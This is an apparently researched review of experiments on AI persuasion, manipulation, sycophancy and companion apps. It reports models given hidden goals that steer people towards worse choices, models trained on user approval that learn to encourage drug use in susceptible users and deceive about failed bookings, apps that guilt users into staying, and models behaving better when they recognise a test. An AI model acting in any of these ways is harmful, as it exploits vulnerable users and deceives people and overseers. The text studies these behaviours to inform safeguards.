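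Efficacy also measures influence whether or not it hurts anyone. Someone the model talked into the safer fund counts the same as someone it talked into the riskier one. Neither option in the sleep version of the health task was self-destructive. People chose between a tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some users groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour.

Beliefs and actions did not always change together. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less than British and American participants in the policy and health tasks, but were more likely to commit money. Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the study's findings don't transfer well from one country to another.

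### More manipulation, often with the same effect

In the policy task, 30.3 per cent of responses contained at least one manipulative cue when the researchers had told the model to use such cues, compared with 8.8 per cent when it had only a covert goal. The higher rate made no detectable difference to what people believed or did in that task. Across all three subjects, the two versions of the model differed significantly in effect on only three of the twelve outcomes.

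Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people changed their beliefs and behaviour less in conversations where the model used them. People changed their beliefs more where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested. A model may also appeal to fear or guilt because someone is already resisting. A companion that set the man against his brother would also disparage other people and sow doubt about them, but here the model was arguing about topics such as railways and facial recognition.

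An AI judge counted the cues. It matched experts' labels about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples. It matched ordinary people's labels only 57 per cent of the time on examples chosen for their difficulty, though experts tended to agree with the judge. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 per cent is probably real, but the exact figures depend on what one counts as a cue.

Health is the subject nearest to self-destructive behaviour, and the model had its weakest effects there. When given only a covert goal, the model strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. Neither version of the model made people significantly more willing to spend money or see an adviser. However, the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, worked unusually well, strengthening belief in 58 per cent of readers compared with 17 per cent in finance. People also found the model more repetitive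 and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have made it stick closely to its script. The results therefore don't show that people resist AI influence over their health.

In health, unlike policy, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs, from 41 to 55 per cent. The researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't measure how often the model used cues on health. The prompt without the cues also told the model to be truthful, so the cues weren't the only difference between the prompts. The extra effect could have come from guilt and fear, from looser treatment of the facts, or from a livelier conversation.

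### Facts as the main lever

Most of the eight cues work on people's feelings or loyalties, but larger experiments on political persuasion suggest that much of a model's influence comes from the amount of information it supplies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, and randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction.

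The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the density of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, similarly found that their models persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the number of claims accounted for much of the models' advantage over expert human persuaders, and also predicted which humans persuaded best.

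This might explain why the extra cues in the Google DeepMind study added so little. Both versions of the model could argue at length, and if the arguments accounted for most of the model's influence, a few appeals to guilt would make little difference.

This was hardly rational persuasion, since some of the facts were false and there were too many claims to weigh in the time available. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since instructing a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The GPT-4o version made more than 25 claims per conversation, and conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average.

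Political opinion may also be a special case. Most people know little about the details of rail policy, so a model can give them plenty of new information, whereas the man knows far more about his family than any chatbot does. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but the man expected a sympathetic listener.

### Steering people towards worse choices

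A few experiments come closer to harmful nudging because they give the model a goal that is bad for the person. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the person to a particular bad option, and earned points for success. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

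Half the study concerned emotional decisions. People imagined having low self-esteem, falling out with a close friend or facing criticism at work, and rated four ways of coping before and after the conversation. The good option was to tackle the problem and draw on other people's support. The bad options were withdrawing, venting without reflection and blaming oneself, which research has linked to depression and anxiety.

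People switched to a bad option in 12.8 per cent of cases with the neutral agent and 42.3 per cent with the manipulative agent. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made little difference, at 41.5 per cent. In the financial half, which included choosing a weight-loss drug, the rate was about 60 per cent with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two figures for the neutral agent in that half, 28.3 and 35.8 per cent, but the gap is large with either one.

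Sabour and colleagues' experiment shows that a capable model doesn't need a list of manipulation tactics to do harm once someone has told it to look for weak points. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough without any special tactics, which slightly overstates the result. Even the agent without the list knew the person's personality traits, and its prompt told it to consider their emotions and vulnerabilities before replying.

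The agent with the list of tactics rarely bullied anyone. In emotional conversations, nearly 46 per cent of its responses used what the researchers call pleasure induction, and only 5 per cent tried to make the person feel guilty. A small remainder fitted none of the listed tactics and mostly reassured people and reinforced what they already thought. About 86 per cent of those who discussed emotional problems with the simpler manipulative agent found it helpful, almost the same as for the neutral agent, and fewer than one in ten mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. A conversation that steers someone towards blaming himself can therefore look much like the companion's sympathy, although these agents, unlike the companion, were instructed to do this.

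Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied a wider range of everyday advice, including health and relationships, with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. In one scenario the user feels lonely and has nobody to talk to, and the model's hidden aim is to make the user depend on it. Other versions of the model had a benign hidden aim or none. People advised by a model with a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The paper words this as "twice as likely", which is the misreading described above. Across the whole study, beliefs moved by almost 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the net shift was small.

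Shen and colleagues also ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations. Only one of the nine resulting scores correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak, at 0.137. That score rated how persuasive the conversation was overall, without looking for particular tactics. This agrees with the Google DeepMind finding on policy, reached by a different method, that the number of manipulative moves in a transcript is a poor guide to how the conversation affected the person.

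### Who and what the experiments leave out

Akbulut and colleagues state that researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment, so no participant in their study took a supplement, and everyone had to pass a quiz on the debriefing. Shen and colleagues kept self-harm out of their scenarios. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition or was having treatment. These were the right decisions, but they leave the people most at risk out of the evidence. It isn't safe to assume that those people would respond as the participants did, only more strongly. A man in despair might be harder to persuade by argument than a healthy volunteer, but more easily influenced by an AI that agrees with him.

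The Google DeepMind study also left out mental health, companionship and romance, which it lists as subjects for later work. These are the settings where people would be most likely to confide what the man confided.

Even a very large experiment would miss rare harms. About 6,800 people in the Google DeepMind study talked to the model. Suppose researchers had followed all of them for a year and found that the conversation had led none of them to serious harm. When an event occurs in none of $n$ independent cases, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about

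$$\frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{6{,}800} \approx 0.00044$$

or roughly 4 people in 10,000. Among a hundred million users, that would be 44,000 people. An experiment can find a modest average effect on everyone and still say almost nothing about a severe effect on a few.

The experiments also involved much less contact than the man had with his companion, which he talked to every night for three weeks. Participants had one conversation or a handful, often of five to ten exchanges, and most of the experiments measured beliefs only at the end of the session. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to some participants after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. So one conversation can have a lasting effect, but we don't know from this whether the influence would build up over nightly conversations. People might instead get bored and stop listening. Participants were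 also paid to talk to a model that somebody else had chosen, so we can learn little about compulsive use from these studies. Trials of companion apps, including work on the messages the apps send when users try to say goodbye, are more relevant to that question.

### The three tests

The experiments give mixed evidence about how AI influences people. In finance, models strengthened beliefs that people already held, as ordinary persuasion would. But the chatbot's reply to the man contained no checkable claim and none of the eight cues, so by either count it should have had almost no influence. Either it had almost none, or it influenced him in a way that neither count measures. None of these experiments can settle this, because none compared a model that only agrees with a person's belief to one that argues for it. Researchers would have to make that comparison using a belief that is safe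 to reinforce.

These experiments provide even less evidence on whether harm occurs without persuasion, because the researchers gave nearly every model a goal and then measured whether it succeeded. Sabour and colleagues' neutral agent is an exception, as it had instructions to help and reassure. People still moved to a worse way of coping in 12.8 per cent of cases. This could be the harm without a persuader that the test of separability requires. But people may also have changed their minds at random, since the study had no group that rated the options twice without talking to anyone. The neutral agent also did more good than harm, as people moved to the best option in 28.2 per cent of cases.

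The evidence on remedies is better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people received advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. About half of them saw on-screen warnings that identified manipulative replies, the tactic used and the motive behind it. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the model's goal without the warnings and 3.3 points with them. The researchers had picked topics on which earlier participants had shifted most, so the benefit may be smaller on other topics. The warnings lowered people's trust in the model more than they lowered their intention to follow its advice.

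The warnings were accurate because the model recorded its tactic and motive for the researchers' system before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues had first used another model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with human readers was rarely better than chance. A companion that has only learned to agree has no hidden plan to record. A warning could still tell the man that it tends to agree with everyone, but someone would have to learn this from how the developer trained it or from many conversations, because the agreement in his own would look like kindness.

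## Experiments on how training produces harmful encouragement

A companion app learns to agree with users during training, before a person starts using it. Researchers have mostly studied how this happens by training models with simulated users and observing what the models learn.

### Learning whom to validate

When users' approval serves as the reward, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model towards the replies that users approved, and each adjusted model writes the next batch for them to judge. Harmful encouragement can emerge without anyone asking for it if the model sometimes produces it by chance, a few users approve of it, and something in the conversation distinguishes those users from others.

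Suppose that 2 per cent of an app's users are susceptible, meaning that they reward harmful agreement. When a user expresses a self-destructive wish, the model can either validate it or question it. The approval rates here are invented:

| | Approve of validation | Approve of questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users (98%) | 20% | 60% |
| Susceptible users (2%) | 90% | 20% |

If the model can't distinguish susceptible users from the rest, it does best by questioning everyone, which earns approval 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 21.4 per cent for validating everyone. If it can distinguish them, it does slightly better by validating the susceptible users and questioning the rest, which earns approval 60.6 per cent of the time.

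That gain of 1.4 points looks trivial, but within conversations with susceptible users the gap is 70 points. Under the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with approval as the reward, a round of training changes the odds of validation as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\beta(r_{\text{validate}} - r_{\text{question}})}$$

At an optimisation pressure of $\beta = 5$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ for susceptible users and shrink by a factor of about 7 for everyone else. If the model starts by validating 1 per cent of the time with both groups, two rounds of training give these rates:

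| Share of replies that validate | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| To susceptible users | 1% | 25% | 92% |
| To ordinary users | 1% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| To all users | 1% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

After one round the overall rate has fallen, so a developer who checked only that rate would conclude that the model had become safer. After two rounds the model validates nearly every susceptible user who expresses such a wish, but the overall rate is still below 2 per cent.

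### The simulated therapy sessions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this process on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In their therapy-style setting, each simulated user described a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs, and expressed a strong wish to give in. Another copy of the model rated the reply as the user might. At first the researchers made every user reward validation. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with advice on how to do it.

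They then had most users reward sensible advice and a small share reward validation. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the model learned to encourage those users while advising everyone else appropriately. It could identify them because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held in a variant where the descriptions didn't indicate this.

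In another setting, which comes closer to nudging, users were undecided about a harmful act, such as trying a first cigarette. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this "manipulative nudging". But they had designed the setting so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, and they concede that this was unrealistic.

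The researchers tried two safeguards. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training worked better, but only in some settings. In therapy conversations, GPT-4o-mini could recognise the harmful replies, yet the model still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that got through. In a setting where a flight booking kept failing, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that the booking had worked, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

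Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, and the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, so it can't show whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

The same thing happened with larger models, from Google's Gemma-2 family. But nearly all the training used conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The researchers also assumed that susceptible users exist, so the experiment shows what a model does if they do, but not how many there are.

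### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, training for approval made a deployed model misbehave, in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew. The update reached all users on a Friday, and according to OpenAI it was clear by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

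Before launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted its standard evaluations and the favourable user trial, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

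So OpenAI used approval both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had gone well. A model that had learned to please people would naturally pass the second check. The episode supports the general mechanism, but it doesn't confirm the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. OpenAI described a model that had become more agreeable overall and reported no sign that it singled out a susceptible minority. It did notice that stored memories of earlier chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. GPT-4o has since become the subject of lawsuits, whose allegations go well beyond this update.

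### What real users reward

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a more controlled study of real users' approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on a reply. They then trained models with this reward at two strengths, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on real users against a model trained without the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

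The more strongly optimised version earned 28 per cent more hearts, a rise from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. According to the paper's introduction, the method maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in the results, with helpfulness down 16 per cent in the stronger version. The heart-predicting model sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because users seldom put hearts on them.

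Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and the chatbot learned to exploit this by saying goodbye too early. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and the optimised versions included about half as many follow-up questions. One would expect the opposite from a system built to keep people talking. In one example, an unhappy user got a reply that offered support resources and dropped the follow-up question, and the reward model scored it higher than the original.

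The choice of signal therefore matters a good deal. Rewarding hearts led to more farewells, but Han and colleagues also list other possible signals, including the mood of a user's next message and whether the user returns the next day. The conversations in the opening case would have scored well on both, because the man wrote that he was glad someone finally saw it and came back every night for three weeks. Anthropic's records of real conversations also suggest that users give higher ratings to potentially disempowering ones.

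Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest, which fits their mathematical analysis.

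They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. User feedback always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, while paid raters usually judge a stranger's conversation.

Sycophancy can also arise without any approval signal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training reduced reliability, even though its instructions for rewriting answers kept every fact in place while adding reassurance, validation of feelings and the tone of a trusted friend. A company could therefore make an AI companion more agreeable by making it warmer, even if it never collected a rating.

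A model can also exploit a vulnerable person without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 15 models in the role of a company's chat assistant and gave each a hidden goal, such as steering a customer to a voucher instead of a larger refund. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 of them used a customer's distress or lack of money to do it. The nine open models treated customers who mentioned feeling very anxious this way more often than calm customers, by 6.7 percentage points after adjusting for how the models behaved with no goal. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than others. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. This is persuasion on a company's behalf, but it shows that a single sentence of instruction can produce the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues got from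 training.

### Tests of conversations in crisis

The first benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) to address the problem focused on product design. DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own interests. According to Jiang and colleagues, it found them in chatbots' replies. One of its categories, user retention, covers attempts to keep people attached to the chatbot. This kind of test is relevant to compulsive use, but a model could do well on it and still handle a suicidal user badly.

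More recent tests simulate a user in crisis. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 simulated conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user becomes steadily more delusional. Another model scores the tested model's replies on how far they confirm the delusion, whether they enable harm, and whether they direct the user to help.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) applied the same three scores to 4,200 simulated conversations with six models. They built 30 fictional users from 40 reported cases. Each user began with small talk, grew more distressed, and expressed thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others in the last four of 16 turns. They ran each story both with a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was sentient or that the user had a divine mission, and with the distress alone.

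Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent. The smaller models often failed to act even when they could detect the danger. In the last four turns, one of them, OLMo-3-7B, directed users to help at least once in 66 per cent of conversations without a delusion but in only 22 per cent of those with one. Yet the models recognised the user's distress almost as often in both kinds of conversation when the researchers asked them to rate it.

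Models were less likely to confirm a delusion when asked to check for one and then write themselves guidance on how to respond. Asking them to assess distress before replying did not have this effect. Some models were poor at detecting delusions. OLMo-3-7B missed 80 per cent of delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B flagged delusions in 62 per cent of messages that had none.

Disordered eating has had less attention, but some tests now include it. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) based its 8,640 simulated conversations on reported cases, including anorexia. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reran ten eating-disorder prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and scored whether each reply was harmful and whether it pushed the user to continue the conversation. The second score would detect a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request and then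 offers something else to keep the user talking.

Developers now publish their own results. OpenAI used models to grade GPT-5's replies in difficult conversations before and after an October 2025 update, and Anthropic tested successive versions of Claude on multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (OpenAI) | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5, October 2025: 93% |
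| Emotional reliance (OpenAI) | GPT-5, August 2025: 51% | GPT-5, October 2025: 98% |
| Self-harm intent (OpenAI) | GPT-5, August 2025: 87% | GPT-5, October 2025: 93% |
| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |

These scores are shares of acceptable replies on deliberately hard material, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that human experts judged the new GPT-5 to give 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That is a smaller improvement than the automated scores might suggest, but the experts compared the new model with a different older one, so the two results needn't conflict.

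Models have continued to improve, though not steadily. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains on conversations in which no single message reveals an intention to self-harm. For users under 18, eating disorders were among the areas that improved most. But Anthropic found that some of Claude Mythos 5's replies about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, which wouldn't automatically fix other companies' apps built on the same model. The next version, Mythos 5.1, performed about as well as Mythos 5 overall in multi-turn tests.

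Outside tests reported in Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) also found that leading chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still could not deal safely with the full range of teenagers' mental health problems. The man's case is less obvious because he never mentions suicide and says only that his family would be better off without him.

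### Do safeguards wear down?

A model that passes a single-message test may still fail in a longer conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng (2026) tested three leading models in long mental health conversations. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the tester followed a fixed script of rising pressure, and after 4.64 when the tester adapted to their replies. Cheng attributes the drift to the models' attempts to comfort the user, which plausibly describes what happened to the man's companion.

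But length alone doesn't explain it. In Aquilina and colleagues' conversations, how quickly distress mounted had no detectable effect on the average result. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more careful as the delusional conversations went on, directing users to help in 67 per cent of its replies at the first sign of mild distress and in nearly all of them by the eighth turn. The rate for the weaker models stayed near zero.

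How long a model had been accepting the user's premises was a better predictor. In delusional conversations, the longer a model had accepted them, the less often it tried to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was weakly positive (0.26). Validating the user's feelings was associated with fewer such attempts in both kinds of conversation. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to intervene later, but the correlations don't establish this, because a model that is bad at recognising delusions would also accept more premises and intervene less.

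Even a 16-turn conversation is short compared with three weeks of nightly conversations. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates 60 sessions with a crisis at the thirtieth, and tests whether the assistant believes a user's later, unsupported claim of recovery. Anthropic also stress-tests its models by having them continue real conversations that have already become worrying, which shows whether a model can change course after an earlier model has gone along with the user.

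### The limits of simulated people

Because simulated users cannot be harmed, a test that relies on them can show that a reply confirmed a delusion but not that it strengthened anyone's belief. Aquilina and colleagues say that they measured how models respond, not what happens to patients. Their fictional users were also more stylised than people in real chat logs. Two raters with clinical training agreed well with the intended level of distress but less well on whether a message was delusional.

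Real people in crisis may say little, joke about it or close the app. A language model playing a person in crisis usually keeps talking and reveals things on schedule, which probably makes the danger easier to spot and could make the tested models look safer than they are. The tested models could also look worse than they are if the simulated user pushes in ways that few people would. Correcting for either bias requires comparing simulations with records of real conversations.

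The test scores have limitations. Aquilina and colleagues' automated judge agreed well with human annotators on safety but only fairly on empathy, where the humans often disagreed with one another too. The tests count directing someone to professional help as a success, whether or not it would help that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.5 but more dismissive of users' feelings, and a dismissed user might switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Models may also behave better because they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

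### How training bears on distinctness

A model can learn to encourage self-destructive acts because encouragement wins approval, without any goal of changing the user's mind. But its replies can still persuade. When Williams and colleagues' model hid the risks from undecided users, it acted like a dishonest salesman, however it had learned to do so. The therapy setting is a less clear case of persuasion, because those users already wanted to act and the model mainly approved. Experiments with simulated users can't show whether such approval influences real people.

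For the same reason, simulations can't provide an actual case of someone harmed without persuasion. But they do show that a model can start encouraging harm without its developer wanting to persuade anyone, which makes such cases more likely to exist.

The same kind of reward led Williams and colleagues' models to deceive customers about bookings and to encourage drug use, so relying less on user approval in training should reduce both manipulation and harmful encouragement. Testing and crisis response need more specific measures. OpenAI had to add tests for sycophancy because its existing safety tests did not cover it, and Aquilina and colleagues' weaker models needed explicit guidance about delusions even though they could already recognise distress. A ban on manipulative arguments would not have provided those tests or that guidance.

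## Trials and surveys of companion apps and compulsive use

Someone who says goodbye to a companion app has already decided to stop, so the app's reply is a good place to look for design that keeps people talking against their wishes. Researchers can also study these replies without putting anyone in danger.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to these apps. On three apps, nearly a quarter of users did. The researchers then collected 1,200 replies to staged goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

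The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to 31.2 per cent. Four exchanges are too few for a relationship to develop, so the apps seem to produce such replies by default.

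To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion either wished them a calm day or used one of five tactics, in wording taken from the apps. People could leave at once using a clearly visible button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies | Average stay after goodbye |
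|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | Says that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested |
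| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user well | – | 16 seconds |

Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The most effective line was also the mildest, in which the chatbot said it had one more thing to say before the user left. The paper describes the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. That figure counts messages, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60. It is so large mainly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye.

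People also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed to hear the "one more thing". Anger helped to explain why they wrote more messages but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people typed a retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt helped to explain what people did, though some of the lines seem written to cause guilt. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that a single short chat is not enough to make anyone feel guilty towards a chatbot.

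Politeness may help explain why people kept talking after saying goodbye, though it was not among the feelings they rated. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, 75 per cent of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely. After one chatbot described grabbing a person by the arm, the person offered to come back after eight o'clock.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Another 1,137 people only read the exchange and said how they would react. The needy and restraining replies made them much more inclined to give up the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although they saw it as manipulative. It was also the most effective tactic, so companies have little reason to expect that customers will punish them for using it.

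An extra 82 seconds is far from compulsive use. If the tactic worked every night for a year, it would add about eight hours, and most people would presumably learn to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know whether companies wrote these lines, trained their models to produce them or got them by accident. Training for engagement doesn't always produce them, since training Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions made it say goodbye more often.

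These replies are manipulation by most of the philosophical definitions, because they are meant to change what the user does without giving a reason for it. Manipulation is an illegitimate form of influence related to persuasion, so the replies are not evidence of a new kind of harm. They also weren't needed to keep the man using his companion, since he came back every night without being asked.

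### Weeks with a chatbot

To study the effects of regular use, Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company after one week and after two, but not after three. Within that group, people with signs of psychological vulnerability reported no more impact than the others.

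With about 78 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large average effect but not a modest one. Four weeks after the payments stopped, among those who answered the follow-up survey, 22 per cent of the Replika group had kept using the app, compared with 62 per cent of the word-game group. A companion app doesn't seem to hook everyone who tries it. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently.

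In a larger trial, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

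People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. This finding most supports worries about heavy use, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use the chatbot more, so it is unclear whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use it more. The associations were also weak. Guingrich and Graziano, who summarise an earlier version of the paper, give coefficients no larger than 0.06. They also point out that every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show how participants would have fared without it.

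The same trial did find an effect on whom people want to confide in. Before and after the 28 days, participants answered questions about whether they wanted to discuss personal issues with an AI, a human, both or neither (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*).

| Assigned conversation | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
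| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the difference between personal and non-personal conversations is probably causal. People whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier preference, but this is only a correlation.

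This is the closest result in any trial to the man who spends his evenings with a companion and doesn't ring his brother, but the resemblance is limited. Most people in every group would still choose a human, and Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned topic on how much people actually socialised. People's stated preferences had changed, but apparently not their behaviour, at least within a month. The trial also probably lost many of the people who found the chatbot boring, since only 981 of the 2,539 who enrolled remained after the researchers removed those who dropped out, skipped sessions or wrote too little.

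### Wanting it more and liking it less

Neither trial varied the chatbot's own relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to relationship-seeking through humour, claims of feeling and signs of interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

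The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. People talked for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one. The first seven results are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last two are in standard deviations.

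| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

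The null results on health are more informative than the Replika trial's because the sample was much larger. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of the model's warmth on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so an important average effect in either direction is unlikely.

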